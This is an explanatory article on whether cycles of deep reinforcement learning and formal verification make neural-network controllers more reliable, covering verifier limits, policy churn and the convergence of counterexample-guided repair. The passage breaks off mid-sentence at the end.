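# Does repeated training and verification make neural-network controllers more reliable?

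## The train-and-verify cycle and the doubt about it

A neural-network controller is a neural network that takes in the current state of a physical or simulated system and outputs an action to steer it. Engineers often train such controllers by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a program adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. They can then check the result with formal verification, which proves whether a system meets a precise requirement. When the check fails, an obvious response is to train the network further and check it again until it passes. It is less clear whether this repetition makes controllers more reliable, partly because "more reliable" can mean several things.

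### A controller and its training

The mountain car is a standard practice problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the left hill first and use the run down. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, trained a controller for this problem and then checked it with the verification tool that gives the paper its name. The state of their car is its position p and velocity v, the action is a force u between −1 and 1, and at each step the car moves as follows:

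pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015 uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ)

The cosine term represents gravity. The bottom of the valley is near p = −0.52, and between about −0.31 and 0.31 gravity pulls the car back harder than the engine can push it at full throttle. The car starts at rest, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, which discourages heavy use of the engine, and reaching the goal adds 100. By convention, the task counts as solved when the car's total reward averages at least 90 over 100 consecutive runs.

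The controller (also called a policy) is a network with two inputs, p and v, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and one output, u. That makes 337 weights and biases, the network's parameters. Write θ for the whole list of them. Policy-gradient methods, a family of DRL algorithms much used for continuous actions, look for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over random starts and random exploration. The training program lets the car drive, estimates from the recorded runs in which direction J rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in that direction: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), with α the step size. Then it does the same again, many times over.

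Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that optimising a reward by experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. J is an average, so it can be high even if the controller falls short from some starts. For the mountain car, starts between −0.6 and −0.59 make up one twentieth of all starts. If the controller earned 88 instead of 90 on every one of them, its overall average would drop by 0.1, and nobody would notice that in a test of 100 runs.

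### Properties, and what a verifier can answer

A property leaves no room for exceptions. In its basic form, which Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, set out for the field, it requires that for any input x in a set X the network f produces an output in a set Y:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

A property might require, for example, that the controller push left whenever the car stands still between −0.52 and −0.50. This covers only a single action, but an engineer usually cares more about the whole run, so the property has to include the car as well as the network. Ivanov and colleagues write this closed-loop property as ξ(X₀) ⇒ ψ(x(t)) for all t ≥ 0, which means that if the initial states meet condition ξ, every state the system goes on to reach meets condition ψ. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property requires that something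 good eventually happens. For the mountain car, Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the car gets up the hill from every permitted start with a total reward of at least 90. This is much harder to check than a property of one action, because each action changes the next input and the verifier has to follow the network through about a hundred applications.

A verifier can prove the property, report a violation with a counterexample, or give up. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool in this yearly competition earned 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct violation, nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that broke the property, and the organisers ran the network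 on that input to check. The competition tests networks on their own rather than in closed loops, but the heavy penalty makes sense for both, because a verifier that sometimes passes a bad controller is worse than none, while one that sometimes gives up is still useful.

A verifier is sound if it never passes a controller that violates the property in the given model, and complete if it always reaches a definite yes or no, given enough time. Completeness requires a lot of computation. Landers and Doryab explain that exact methods must split each neuron of the common ReLU type (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) into two cases, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For closed loops, completeness may be impossible. Kresse and colleagues note that finding the exact set of states a system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general systems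 that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

Practical tools therefore over-approximate. They compute a set that certainly contains everything the network or the car can do, and usually some things it cannot. For example, in a network with an input x between 0 and 1, two neurons might each copy x, and the output might be one copy minus the other. The true output is then always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron has [0, 1] for both copies and computes [−1, 1] for the output. A property requiring the output to stay within [−0.5, 0.5] holds, but this verifier cannot prove it. A careful tool then returns "unknown", while one that treats the overlap with the forbidden region as a violation returns a spurious counterexample. Cutting the input range in half is enough to prove the property here, because the computed output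 is [−0.5, 0.5] on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1].

In a closed loop, the approximation error from one step carries into the next, so Ivanov and colleagues cut the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and ran the verifier on each. It proved the property for 12 of them, which together cover every start from −0.59 to −0.4. Each proof took between 465 and 1,424 seconds, for a total of about three hours. The verifier failed on the leftmost piece, from −0.6 to −0.59. That failure alone did not show whether the controller or the approximation was at fault, but a run from −0.6 earned a reward of only 88, which showed that the controller was.

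### The cycle

What should one do with that 88? Ivanov and colleagues suggested retraining the network with more runs from the leftmost piece, since training had probably started few runs there. They reported no such retraining. Had they done it and then verified the new network, they would have gone once round the following loop, which is the train-and-verify cycle in its general form:

1. Train the controller by DRL, beginning from its current parameters.
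2. Run the verifier on the controller, the model of the system and the property.
3. If the verifier proves the property, stop and return the controller.
4. If the budget has run out, stop without a verified controller.
5. Turn the verifier's result into a change in the training, and go back to line 1.

Line 5 is deliberately vague because methods differ at this step. They may add counterexamples to the training runs, alter the reward, divide the state space more finely, or restrict what the next update may change. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), which studies classifiers rather than controllers, calls the general pattern of retraining with a property in mind the "continuous verification cycle". It also gives a reason to change the training, which is that ordinary training rarely produces a network that a verifier can pass. On an accurate network trained in the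 usual way, the verifier succeeded in only 0 to 1.5 per cent of cases.

The guarantee comes entirely from line 3. If the verifier is sound, any controller that leaves the loop there satisfies the property in the model. Nothing in the five lines requires the second round's controller to be better than the first's, and the first round's proofs do not carry over. Retraining the mountain-car controller on the leftmost piece would make it a different function of position and velocity, so the 12 proofs would have to be redone, which would take another three hours. Kresse and colleagues say the drawback of retraining is that it changes the controller globally and may thereby introduce new failures. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, uses the term "retraining tax" for the work of updating and rechecking a whole policy to close a local gap. It argues that a change spread through a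 network's parameters is hard to inspect, delimit and certify locally, and that newer techniques such as adapters and replay of old data reduce this work but do not eliminate it. Both papers describe a risk that follows from how networks store what they learn, but experiments are needed to show how often new failures actually occur.

### The claim of 2022

Jin and colleagues stated the doubt directly in their 2022 paper introducing Trainify, a system for training controllers that a verifier can check. They wrote, "No evidence shows that the iterative training and verification help improve system reliability". They reasoned that tuning a network's parameters may affect its properties unpredictably, because nobody can explain how the network arrives at its outputs.

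The sentence comes in a complaint about verifying only after training has finished. A good example of that practice is Verily, which Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* as the first tool of its kind for DRL. They took three finished systems (a cloud-computing scheduler, a video streamer and an Internet congestion controller), wrote requirements for each, and found counterexamples to several. They proposed that such counterexamples could guide changes to the network's architecture or identify situations in which a hand-written rule should override the network. They also proposed using verification to test whether a system is "sufficiently trained", and said that the systems might still meet the requirements with enough training on enough data. This assumes that more training moves a network towards satisfying the property, an assumption that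 Jin and colleagues questioned.

Trainify proposes another cycle as the remedy, one that verifies during training and refines its division of the state space after each failure. Taken literally, the paper's sentence would count against Trainify too. The sensible reading is narrower, that more training of the same kind after a late failed check had no record of producing more reliable systems. This describes the literature of the time and does not show that the practice fails.

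They cited only one paper to support their reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which studied why published DRL results were so hard to reproduce. Henderson and colleagues ran four well-known algorithms on simulated robots, mostly a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. They varied one thing at a time, generally with five runs per setting, and measured average reward.

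The differences were large. With the algorithm PPO on the HalfCheetah task, a policy network with two layers of 64 neurons reached an average reward of about 2,200, while one with layers of 400 and 300 neurons ended at about −1,180. Three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, gave roughly 1,940, 830 and 200 on the same task with the same network size. Rescaling the reward by a constant could stop learning altogether in some settings and had inconsistent effects in others. The best-known result concerns random seeds, which determine a run's initial weights and other chance events. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and compared the groups' learning curves. The difference was significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only in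 their random seeds.

The study by Henderson and colleagues is at best indirect evidence that retraining disturbs a network's verified properties. They ran no verifier and stated no requirement that had to hold for every state in a set. Apart from seeds, they mostly varied hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training starts, whereas Jin and colleagues wrote of tuning the parameters. Henderson and colleagues also compared separate runs, each from its own initial weights. A train-and-verify cycle changes one network further, so the relevant comparison is between that network before and after the change. The study does show that a controller can earn reward without behaving as intended. In a swimming task, an algorithm could collect a return of about 130 by having the robot curl up and flail. The study also lends the claim about retraining some plausibility, since a process so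 sensitive to its starting conditions might well be erratic in other respects.

This result is better evidence for a point that Jin and colleagues did not use it to make, which is that a single controller's improvement after a round of verification and retraining proves very little. If ten identical runs can split into two groups that look like different algorithms, the improvement could be luck. It could also come from longer training, with no verifier involved. Showing that the cycle caused it would take several seeds and a comparison with ordinary training of equal length.

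### What "help improve system reliability" could mean

The phrase runs together three questions which can have different answers.

The train-and-verify cycle can produce a verified controller even if retraining has unpredictable effects. Suppose each retraining is no better than a fresh random draw, with a one-in-ten chance of producing a controller that passes verification. The cycle would still succeed after ten rounds on average, and the final proof would be valid. But unpredictable updates remove any assurance of success. Kresse and colleagues note that repair by fine-tuning generally forfeits guarantees of termination and progress. If the chance of passing is zero, because the network is too small, the property is unattainable or the verifier is too coarse to prove it, the cycle will never succeed, however many rounds it runs.

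The cycle can end with a controller that passes verification even if successive rounds do not improve it, as in the random-draw case. To tell whether the rounds improve the controller, one needs a measure that applies to controllers that have not yet passed, such as the share of starting states for which the verifier can prove the property, or the number of regressions (properties that held before an update and fail after it). After a second round on the mountain car, the verifier might be able to prove the leftmost piece but no longer the one between −0.50 and −0.48. The count would still be 12 out of 13, and whether that is progress depends on which starting states matter.

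Jin and colleagues defined reliability as meeting safety and functional requirements set in advance, so by their definition any train-and-verify cycle that ends has produced a reliable controller. Most people who use a controller would also want to know how often it fails, including under conditions that the verified property leaves out. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tested this on the verified mountain-car controller of Ivanov and colleagues. They kept to the verified range of starting positions but gave the car a small random initial velocity instead of starting it at rest. In 50 million simulated runs, the reward was 90 or less about 800 times, a rate of 1.6 in 100,000. That failure rate is low, and the proof is still correct, but the proof covers only cars that start at rest.

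## How a change of parameters alters what the controller does

One reason Jin and colleagues gave for their doubt is that tuning a network's parameters affects its properties unpredictably. A controller small enough to work out by hand shows how far this is true. Each of its parameters has an obvious function, but a change that repairs one property breaks another.

### Two properties and two parameters

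Take a controller that reads a single number x between 0 and 2 and outputs

u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1)

where w and v are the parameters. ReLU(x − 1) is zero up to x = 1 and equals x − 1 from there on, so the second term is off in the lower half of the range and on in the upper half. Suppose an engineer requires two things:

- Property A: u(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1.
- Property B: u(x) ≤ 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 2.

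Each property covers infinitely many states, but it holds for all of them if it holds for the worst one. The output changes linearly on each interval, so the worst state is at one end. With the parameters used here, that state is x = 0.5 for A, where the output is 0.5w, and x = 1.5 for B, where the output is 1.5w − 0.5v.

| w | v | Lowest output on [0.5, 1] | Property A | Highest output on [1.5, 2] | Property B |
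|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.45 | fails | 0.35 | holds |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | holds | 0.5 | fails |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | holds | 0.4 | holds |

In the first row, A fails only for x below about 0.56, the lowest ninth of its interval. The average output is 0.675, so a test that checked only the average would not detect the failure.

The obvious way to repair A is to raise w from 0.9 to 1. All states use the same w, so this adds 0.1x to the output everywhere. The output rises by 0.05 at x = 0.5, which repairs A, and by 0.15 at x = 1.5, which breaks B. Raising v to 2.2 then repairs B without affecting A, because the second term is zero throughout A's interval.

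A person can see that v is the parameter to raise, but a training program that corrects one counterexample at a time goes another way. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive how an update made for one state s changes the output at another state s′. For small steps and a single output, their result amounts to

Δu(s′) ≈ α · g · ∇u(s′)·∇u(s)

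Here ∇u(s) lists how strongly the output at s responds to each parameter, α is the step size, and g is how hard the training pushes the output at s. In the example, ∇u is (0.5, 0) at x = 0.5 and (1.5, −0.5) at x = 1.5. The dot product of the two is 0.75, and that of the first with itself is 0.25. A gradient step meant to correct the output at x = 0.5 therefore moves the output at x = 1.5 three times as far. The step leaves v unchanged because v does not affect the output at x = 0.5. One such step produces the change from the first row of the table to the second.

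The next counterexample is x = 1.5. A gradient step that lowers the output there to 0.4 changes w to 0.94 and v to 2.02, and A fails again, with an output of 0.47. If the program keeps alternating like this, every repair breaks the other property, but the controller gets steadily closer to satisfying both. Each full round removes a tenth of the remaining excess at x = 1.5, so after 22 more rounds the excess is below 0.01, though it never reaches zero. The process would finish if each repair aimed slightly past its threshold.

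An update can also change where a ReLU unit switches on. The 1 in ReLU(x − 1) is a parameter called a bias. If the bias in the last row of the table drops from 1 to 0.7, the second term is also on for states between 0.7 and 1, the output at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.34, and A fails at the opposite end of its interval from before. The gradients at states below x = 1 would not have revealed this failure, because a unit that is off has a gradient of zero. A trial change that kept the bias above about 0.77 would not have revealed it either, because A still holds there. In a network with several layers, changing an earlier weight also moves the switching points of later units.

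### Computing an effect and foreseeing it

The example is a counterexample if "unpredictably" means that nobody can compute what a parameter change does. Both properties hold whenever w ≥ 1 and v ≥ 3w − 0.8, so they still hold after any change that keeps w and v within those bounds. A larger ReLU network is also a finite formula, and a complete verifier can decide any property of its outputs.

The claim is more plausible if it means that nobody can foresee the effect without verifying again. The two inequalities fit this reading, because deriving them was itself a verification for many values of w and v at once. That was easy with one ReLU unit, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the general problem is NP-hard. This means no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. *Complexity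 of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard (coNP is the matching class for proofs that no violation exists) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The difficulty of checking a network depends heavily on its number of inputs. A layer of 16 ReLU units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 137 regions and computes a linear function on each. With ten inputs, the same layer can produce 58,651 regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration of the regions is essentially optimal with respect to the number of inputs, even when the weights are small and sparse. These are worst-case results, and a network with two inputs, like the mountain-car controller, is not hard to check on its own. The three hours spent verifying that controller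 went into following the network and the car together.

Checking whether an update preserves a verified property is, in general, at least as hard as verifying a network from scratch. Suppose a program could do this check quickly for any verified network and any update. One could start with a network whose weights are all zero and whose final bias satisfies the property, then treat the change to any other network as an update. The program would then verify that other network quickly, which the hardness results rule out on standard assumptions. This argument allows updates of any size, however. One can often bound the effect of a small update in advance, and methods that certify a range of parameters use such bounds.

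Safety is undecidable in general for closed loops over unlimited time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that this remains true with a ReLU controller even if the controlled system is trivial, because a network whose output returns as its next input can imitate a simple computer. This limit applies to the first controller as much as to the retrained one, so it isn't specific to updates.

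Raising w broke B even though the two-parameter controller is not opaque at all, which counts against Jin and colleagues' explanation that the unpredictability comes from the opacity of neural networks. Opacity doesn't rule out verification either, since a verifier can prove properties of networks that nobody can explain. It does make it harder to choose a good repair. In the example, one can see that v should change, but none of the mountain-car controller's 337 parameters is the obvious one to change.

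### Small changes in a closed loop

A and B each concern a single action. When the controller acts repeatedly, a small change in its output can grow. For example, a system with xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ stays where it is unless the controller moves it. Suppose the controller always outputs 0 before an update and 0.01x after it. From a starting state of 0.001, the first action changes by only 0.00001, but the state now grows by 1 per cent at each step and reaches about 21 after 1,000 steps. If the update had produced −0.01x, a change of the same size, the state would have shrunk towards zero.

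Some loops behave differently. If the system halves its state at each step before the action is added, a constant error ε in the action never shifts the state by more than 2ε. An update that causes failure in one system can therefore be harmless in another.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for controllers that imitate an expert. It constructs systems in which deviating from the expert by a relative size δ for H steps can reduce the reward by an amount that grows exponentially in Hδ, while the squared error in the imitated actions stays at most of order Hδ². For small δ that error looks negligible, so monitoring only the error during training will not reveal the loss of reward.

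Marzari and colleagues point out that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because errors compound. A parameter update may therefore preserve every verified property of single actions but break a closed-loop property.

### How many actions one update changes

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measures how large these changes are in practice for agents that play Atari video games. Such an agent estimates a value for each available action and takes the one with the highest value, called the greedy action. Schaul and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 games with three random seeds each. They compared the network before and after a single update, on states drawn from the agent's recorded experience.

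One update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 per cent for R2D2. DoubleDQN learns from 32 recorded steps of play per update, so the update used almost none of the affected states. Practitioners expected much slower change. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed about 5 per cent of greedy actions.

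Schaul and colleagues then tried removing possible causes of the changes. The changes continued when the training data came from a fixed source, and also when the network learned from recorded rewards instead of its own estimates. They dropped sharply when the researchers froze part of the network so that only a linear function could still learn. Schaul and colleagues conclude that the changes require both noisy updates and a deep network in which any update can affect every state. Shared weights alone are not enough, since a linear function also shares its weights among states.

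The percentages do not translate directly into broken properties. In many states several actions are equally good, for example while a character is falling and the controls do nothing. In Pong, the agent kept changing its actions even though its play was arguably optimal. A property that forbids one of 18 actions might still hold after many such changes, while one that requires a single action across a large set of states probably would not. Greedy actions also change easily, because a tiny change in two nearly equal values can reverse their order. A continuous output, such as the mountain car's throttle, changes gradually instead.

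Tang and Berseth extended the study to algorithms for continuous actions. They define churn as the change in a network's output on states outside the batch it was just trained on, and they found it in several of these algorithms, including PPO, TD3 and SAC. PPO has a mechanism meant to keep an update from changing the policy too much, but it acts only on states in the current batch, so the policy can still exceed the limit on other states.

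Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises differences between the current network's outputs on those states and the previous version's. It reduced churn and usually raised the reward. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO with a network four times the usual width reached an average reward of about 3,014 without CHAIN and about 4,917 with it, after ten million steps and over six seeds. On one of six maze datasets, however, the version that penalises policy changes scored 27 instead of 30, a difference within the noise. CHAIN's limitation for verification is that it reduces the average change on sampled states but does not bound the change at the worst state, which determines whether a property holds.

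### How much reward one update changes

Block and colleagues measured how parameter changes affect whole runs. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller for simulated walking robots and made the task as easy as they could. They gave the networks 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each, the robot's motion and the expert's actions were deterministic once a run had started, and some of the networks were of the same type as the expert's. During training, the error in predicting the expert's actions fell smoothly, but the reward on a two-legged walker swung widely, even between consecutive updates.

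Over 278 variations of the experiment, neither larger networks nor standard regularisation removed the swings. Smaller steps and larger batches did reduce them, at the cost of slower training. The most practical remedy was to keep a running average of the parameters,

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

and to use θ̃ as the controller. This reduced the swings in every set-up they tried and never lowered performance. All of this concerns imitation, though, and Block and colleagues observed that the effect seems weaker in reinforcement learning, where the network trains on the states that its own actions lead to.

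In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 controllers from various stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. They applied 1,000 alternative single updates to each, varying only the data used to compute the update, and ran every resulting controller for 1,000 steps from the same starting state. Controllers with the same average reward differed greatly in how well they tolerated an update. For some, up to roughly one update in ten cut the reward to half its most common value or less.

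Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of controllers, one successful and one failing, that were each one update away from the same original. The two collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep, such as a fall. The update had changed the action at some critical moment, which ruined the rest of the run, but it had not made the robot's gait worse overall. Such a change would hardly affect an average over states, but it would violate a closed-loop property that forbids falling.

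Rahn and colleagues also tested mixtures of two controllers' parameters, ranging from all of one to all of the other. The reward often collapsed at some mixtures when the controllers came from different training runs, but almost never when they came from the same run, even if more than 100,000 updates separated them. Large differences between separate runs, like those that Henderson and colleagues reported, therefore don't reliably predict what happens when one run continues.

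Rahn and colleagues modified TD3 to test each update before accepting it. The modified algorithm samples further updates from the new controller, averages the worst of the resulting rewards, and discards the update if that average has dropped too far. After 40 steps, the controllers were less prone to collapse than those from ordinary TD3. The procedure resembles a train-and-verify cycle, but with a sampled test instead of a verifier.

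Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried a method that needs less computation. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They had the critic predict a whole distribution of rewards and penalised heavy tails in it, as measured by kurtosis. They trained on four simulated robots with ten seeds each and measured how widely the reward varied after a single update. The figures below are standard deviations, so lower values mean steadier reward.

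| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by three quarters on Walker2D and Hopper, but on HalfCheetah both methods widened it. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the critic predicts actual rewards poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was 0.20 on Walker2D and 0.74 on HalfCheetah, which is consistent with their suggestion, but four robots are too few to establish it.

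A controller's sensitivity to parameter changes also depends partly on how it was trained. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far a policy's weights can shift at random before half of 64 altered copies can no longer do the task. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards the better ones, tolerated shifts 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained by PPO did, depending on the thresholds chosen.

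### Weight changes checked against properties

None of the studies of churn and reward used a verifier. Their results make it plausible that updates often break properties, but measuring actions and rewards can't establish whether they do. A robot that stops moving loses most of its reward but may satisfy every safety property. A property can also fail at a state that no test run visits, without changing the measured reward.

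Two studies are more relevant because they changed a network's weights and then verified the result. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained policies for five small simulated tasks and removed connections from the networks by setting weights to zero. They checked each policy with a model checker, which builds every state the policy can reach in a finite model of the task and computes the probability that the requirement holds, rather than estimating it from test runs.

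The effects of removing connections from a network varied widely. In an obstacle-avoidance task, cutting the network off from one of its inputs lowered the probability of no collision from 0.68 to 0.25. But a taxi policy still completed two jobs with probability 1 after losing one coordinate of the passenger's location, and a stock-trading policy still avoided bankruptcy with certainty after losing the selling price. No layer was consistently more important than the others. Removing more connections did not always do more harm, and the probability of completing two taxi jobs even rose slightly when about 42 per cent of the first layer was removed. These results confirm that the effect of a weight change depends on the property and is hard to guess, although cutting off a whole input is a far cruder change than a training update.

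*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a clear regression. A large language model wrote the weights of small networks directly, without gradient training, and then edited them in response to errors. One task required a taxi to complete two jobs and, until it had done so, never to carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. The language model then edited the weights using a list of the network's wrong choices. The share of optimal choices rose to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One further edit, with the model checker's result as feedback, restored that probability to 1.

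In this edit, "optimal" meant optimal for meeting this same requirement. The explanation is that the percentage counts all states equally, including those the taxi never reaches under its policy. Most of the original errors were in such states and did no harm. The few errors that the edit left or introduced were on the taxi's actual route, where a single wrong action can violate the requirement.

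This was the only such break in 24 runs, some of which needed no edits. In another run, the same kind of edit repaired a network that had violated the requirement. The case shows that a change that improves a network at almost every state can destroy a verified property, but not how often this happens. Edits by a language model may also affect a network differently than gradient updates do.

Measuring the rate for ordinary training would require verifying successive checkpoints of the same training run and recording which proofs were gained and lost between them. Neither study did this. Researchers who combine training with verification may also run the verifier too late to count these changes. For example, *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 study of robot navigation, estimated violations during training from samples and used formal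 verification only after the policies had converged. Computing time is one obstacle to checking more often. At three hours per controller, verifying 100 checkpoints of the mountain-car controller would take about 300 hours, and comparing several seeds would multiply that.

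## When the cycle ends, and what its ending shows

An update that repairs one property can break another, so a train-and-verify cycle might never end. The two-parameter controller u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1) was an example, because the training program corrected only the latest counterexample each time. Keeping the old counterexamples avoids this problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows when a cycle that keeps them can be proved to stop.

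### Repair as an optimisation problem

Let X be the set of inputs that a property covers, and let f(θ, x) be a number that is zero or more exactly when the network with parameters θ satisfies the property at input x. Repair then means solving this problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

L(θ) measures what the repair costs, for example the training loss or the distance between the new parameters and the old ones. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. Counterexample-guided repair adds them only as it needs them:

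1. Find parameters that minimise L and satisfy the property at every counterexample on the list. The list starts empty.
2. Run the verifier to find the input at which f is lowest.
3. If f is zero or more there, stop. Otherwise add that input to the list and go back to line 1.

The two-parameter controller shows the difference this makes. It had to output at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1, and at most 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 2. Suppose it starts at w = 0.9 and v = 2, and L is the distance from those values. The first check finds a violation at x = 0.5, and the nearest parameters that correct it are w = 1 and v = 2. The second check finds a violation at x = 1.5. Line 1 must now meet the requirements at both listed inputs, and the nearest parameters are w = 1 and v = 2.2, which pass the third check.

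If the algorithm stops, its answer is also the repair with the lowest L. Line 1 minimises L under only some of the constraints, so no network that meets all of them can have a lower L.

This kind of cycle is older than neural-network repair. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, choose a design, search for the conditions under which it does worst, and repeat. They prove that this converges if the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate local optimum to get stuck in) and the worst-case search is exact. Neural-network repair is generally not convex, so their proof does not cover it.

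### What one can prove about stopping

Boetius and colleagues proved that the algorithm stops for linear models when X is a bounded region with flat sides. A linear function on such a region reaches its minimum at a corner, and the region has finitely many corners, so if the algorithm kept going, the verifier would eventually return a corner already on the list. Line 1 ensures that the property holds at every listed input, including that corner. Since that corner is the worst input, the property holds everywhere, and the algorithm stops.

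The same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron if X is a box. When one coordinate of the input changes and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output moves in only one direction or stays level. Any worst input can therefore be moved to a corner of the box, one coordinate at a time, without raising f. So some corner is always among the worst inputs, and the box has finitely many corners.

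For linear models, one can skip the cycle and impose the property at all the corners from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small regression models that look up positions in a database. With the stricter of two error limits, they repaired 72 models. One cycle-based method repaired 58 with at most two rounds, and another repaired 30 with at most five. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small numerical margin, so the other 28 models could not have met the limit with any parameters, and a cycle would have failed on them however long it ran.

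The output of a network with hidden layers can rise and fall several times between corners. The network's worst input can lie anywhere in X and can move whenever the parameters change, so the argument from corners fails.

For unbounded X, Boetius and colleagues found a network on which the algorithm runs forever. In a simplified version, the network has one parameter θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), and the property requires the outputs to add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The objective to minimize is L = ReLU(−θ), which is zero whenever θ ≥ 0. If the algorithm starts at θ = 0, the sum is 0 at x = 0, and raising θ to 1 corrects this while keeping L at zero. The sum is then 0 at x = 1, so θ rises to 2, and so on without end. θ = −1 would satisfy the property for every x, but the algorithm keeps moving away from it.

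This example depends on counterexamples that grow without limit. Real controllers usually have bounded inputs, like the position and velocity of the mountain car. For neural networks with bounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues could prove neither that the algorithm always stops nor that it sometimes runs forever.

Later work does not appear to have settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning, still without a general guarantee. It also described a new way the repair can repeat forever. The method uses a second network, the safety critic, to predict whether a run from a given start will stay safe. If the critic forgets earlier counterexamples while learning new ones, the controller can return to its original parameters. The proposed remedy is again to keep the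 old counterexamples. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classified how hard it is to decide whether a repair exists, but not whether this algorithm finds one. Kresse and colleagues proved that their own repair method ends, but it works with a finite number of regions, actions and time steps.

A small safety margin can guarantee that the cycle ends. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) uses an argument, credited to Mutapcic and Boyd, that a bounded set cannot hold infinitely many separate balls of the same size. The paper deals with convex problems, but the argument also applies to networks under two assumptions. First, line 1 must achieve f ≥ ε at every listed counterexample, for some fixed ε > 0. Second, the weights must stay within fixed limits, so that f changes by at most K when x moves by one unit.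 Any new counterexample has f below zero, while all the old ones have f of at least ε, so the new one must lie at least ε/K away from every old one. A bounded X has room for only finitely many such points, so eventually the verifier passes the network or line 1 finds no suitable parameters.

The limit on the number of rounds can be very large, though. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and ε/K is 0.01, there is room for about 100 counterexamples with one input and about 10²⁰ with ten. A proof that the cycle stops is therefore of little use to someone who can run only 20 rounds.

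The argument also assumes that line 1 succeeds. Retraining a controller by DRL with counterexamples among the starting states makes the property more likely to hold at those states but does not guarantee it. If the property fails again at an old counterexample after retraining, neither this argument nor the proofs for linear models and single neurons apply.

### The worst counterexample or any counterexample

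Line 2 requires the worst violation, but most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Boetius and colleagues call these early-exit verifiers and show that they can keep the algorithm from stopping even with a single parameter. Their network outputs θ − x, and the property requires a non-negative output for every x from 0 to 1, so θ must be at least 1. The cost L is |θ|, so line 1 always picks the smallest θ that satisfies the listed counterexamples. Starting from θ = 0, suppose the verifier returns this input in round N:

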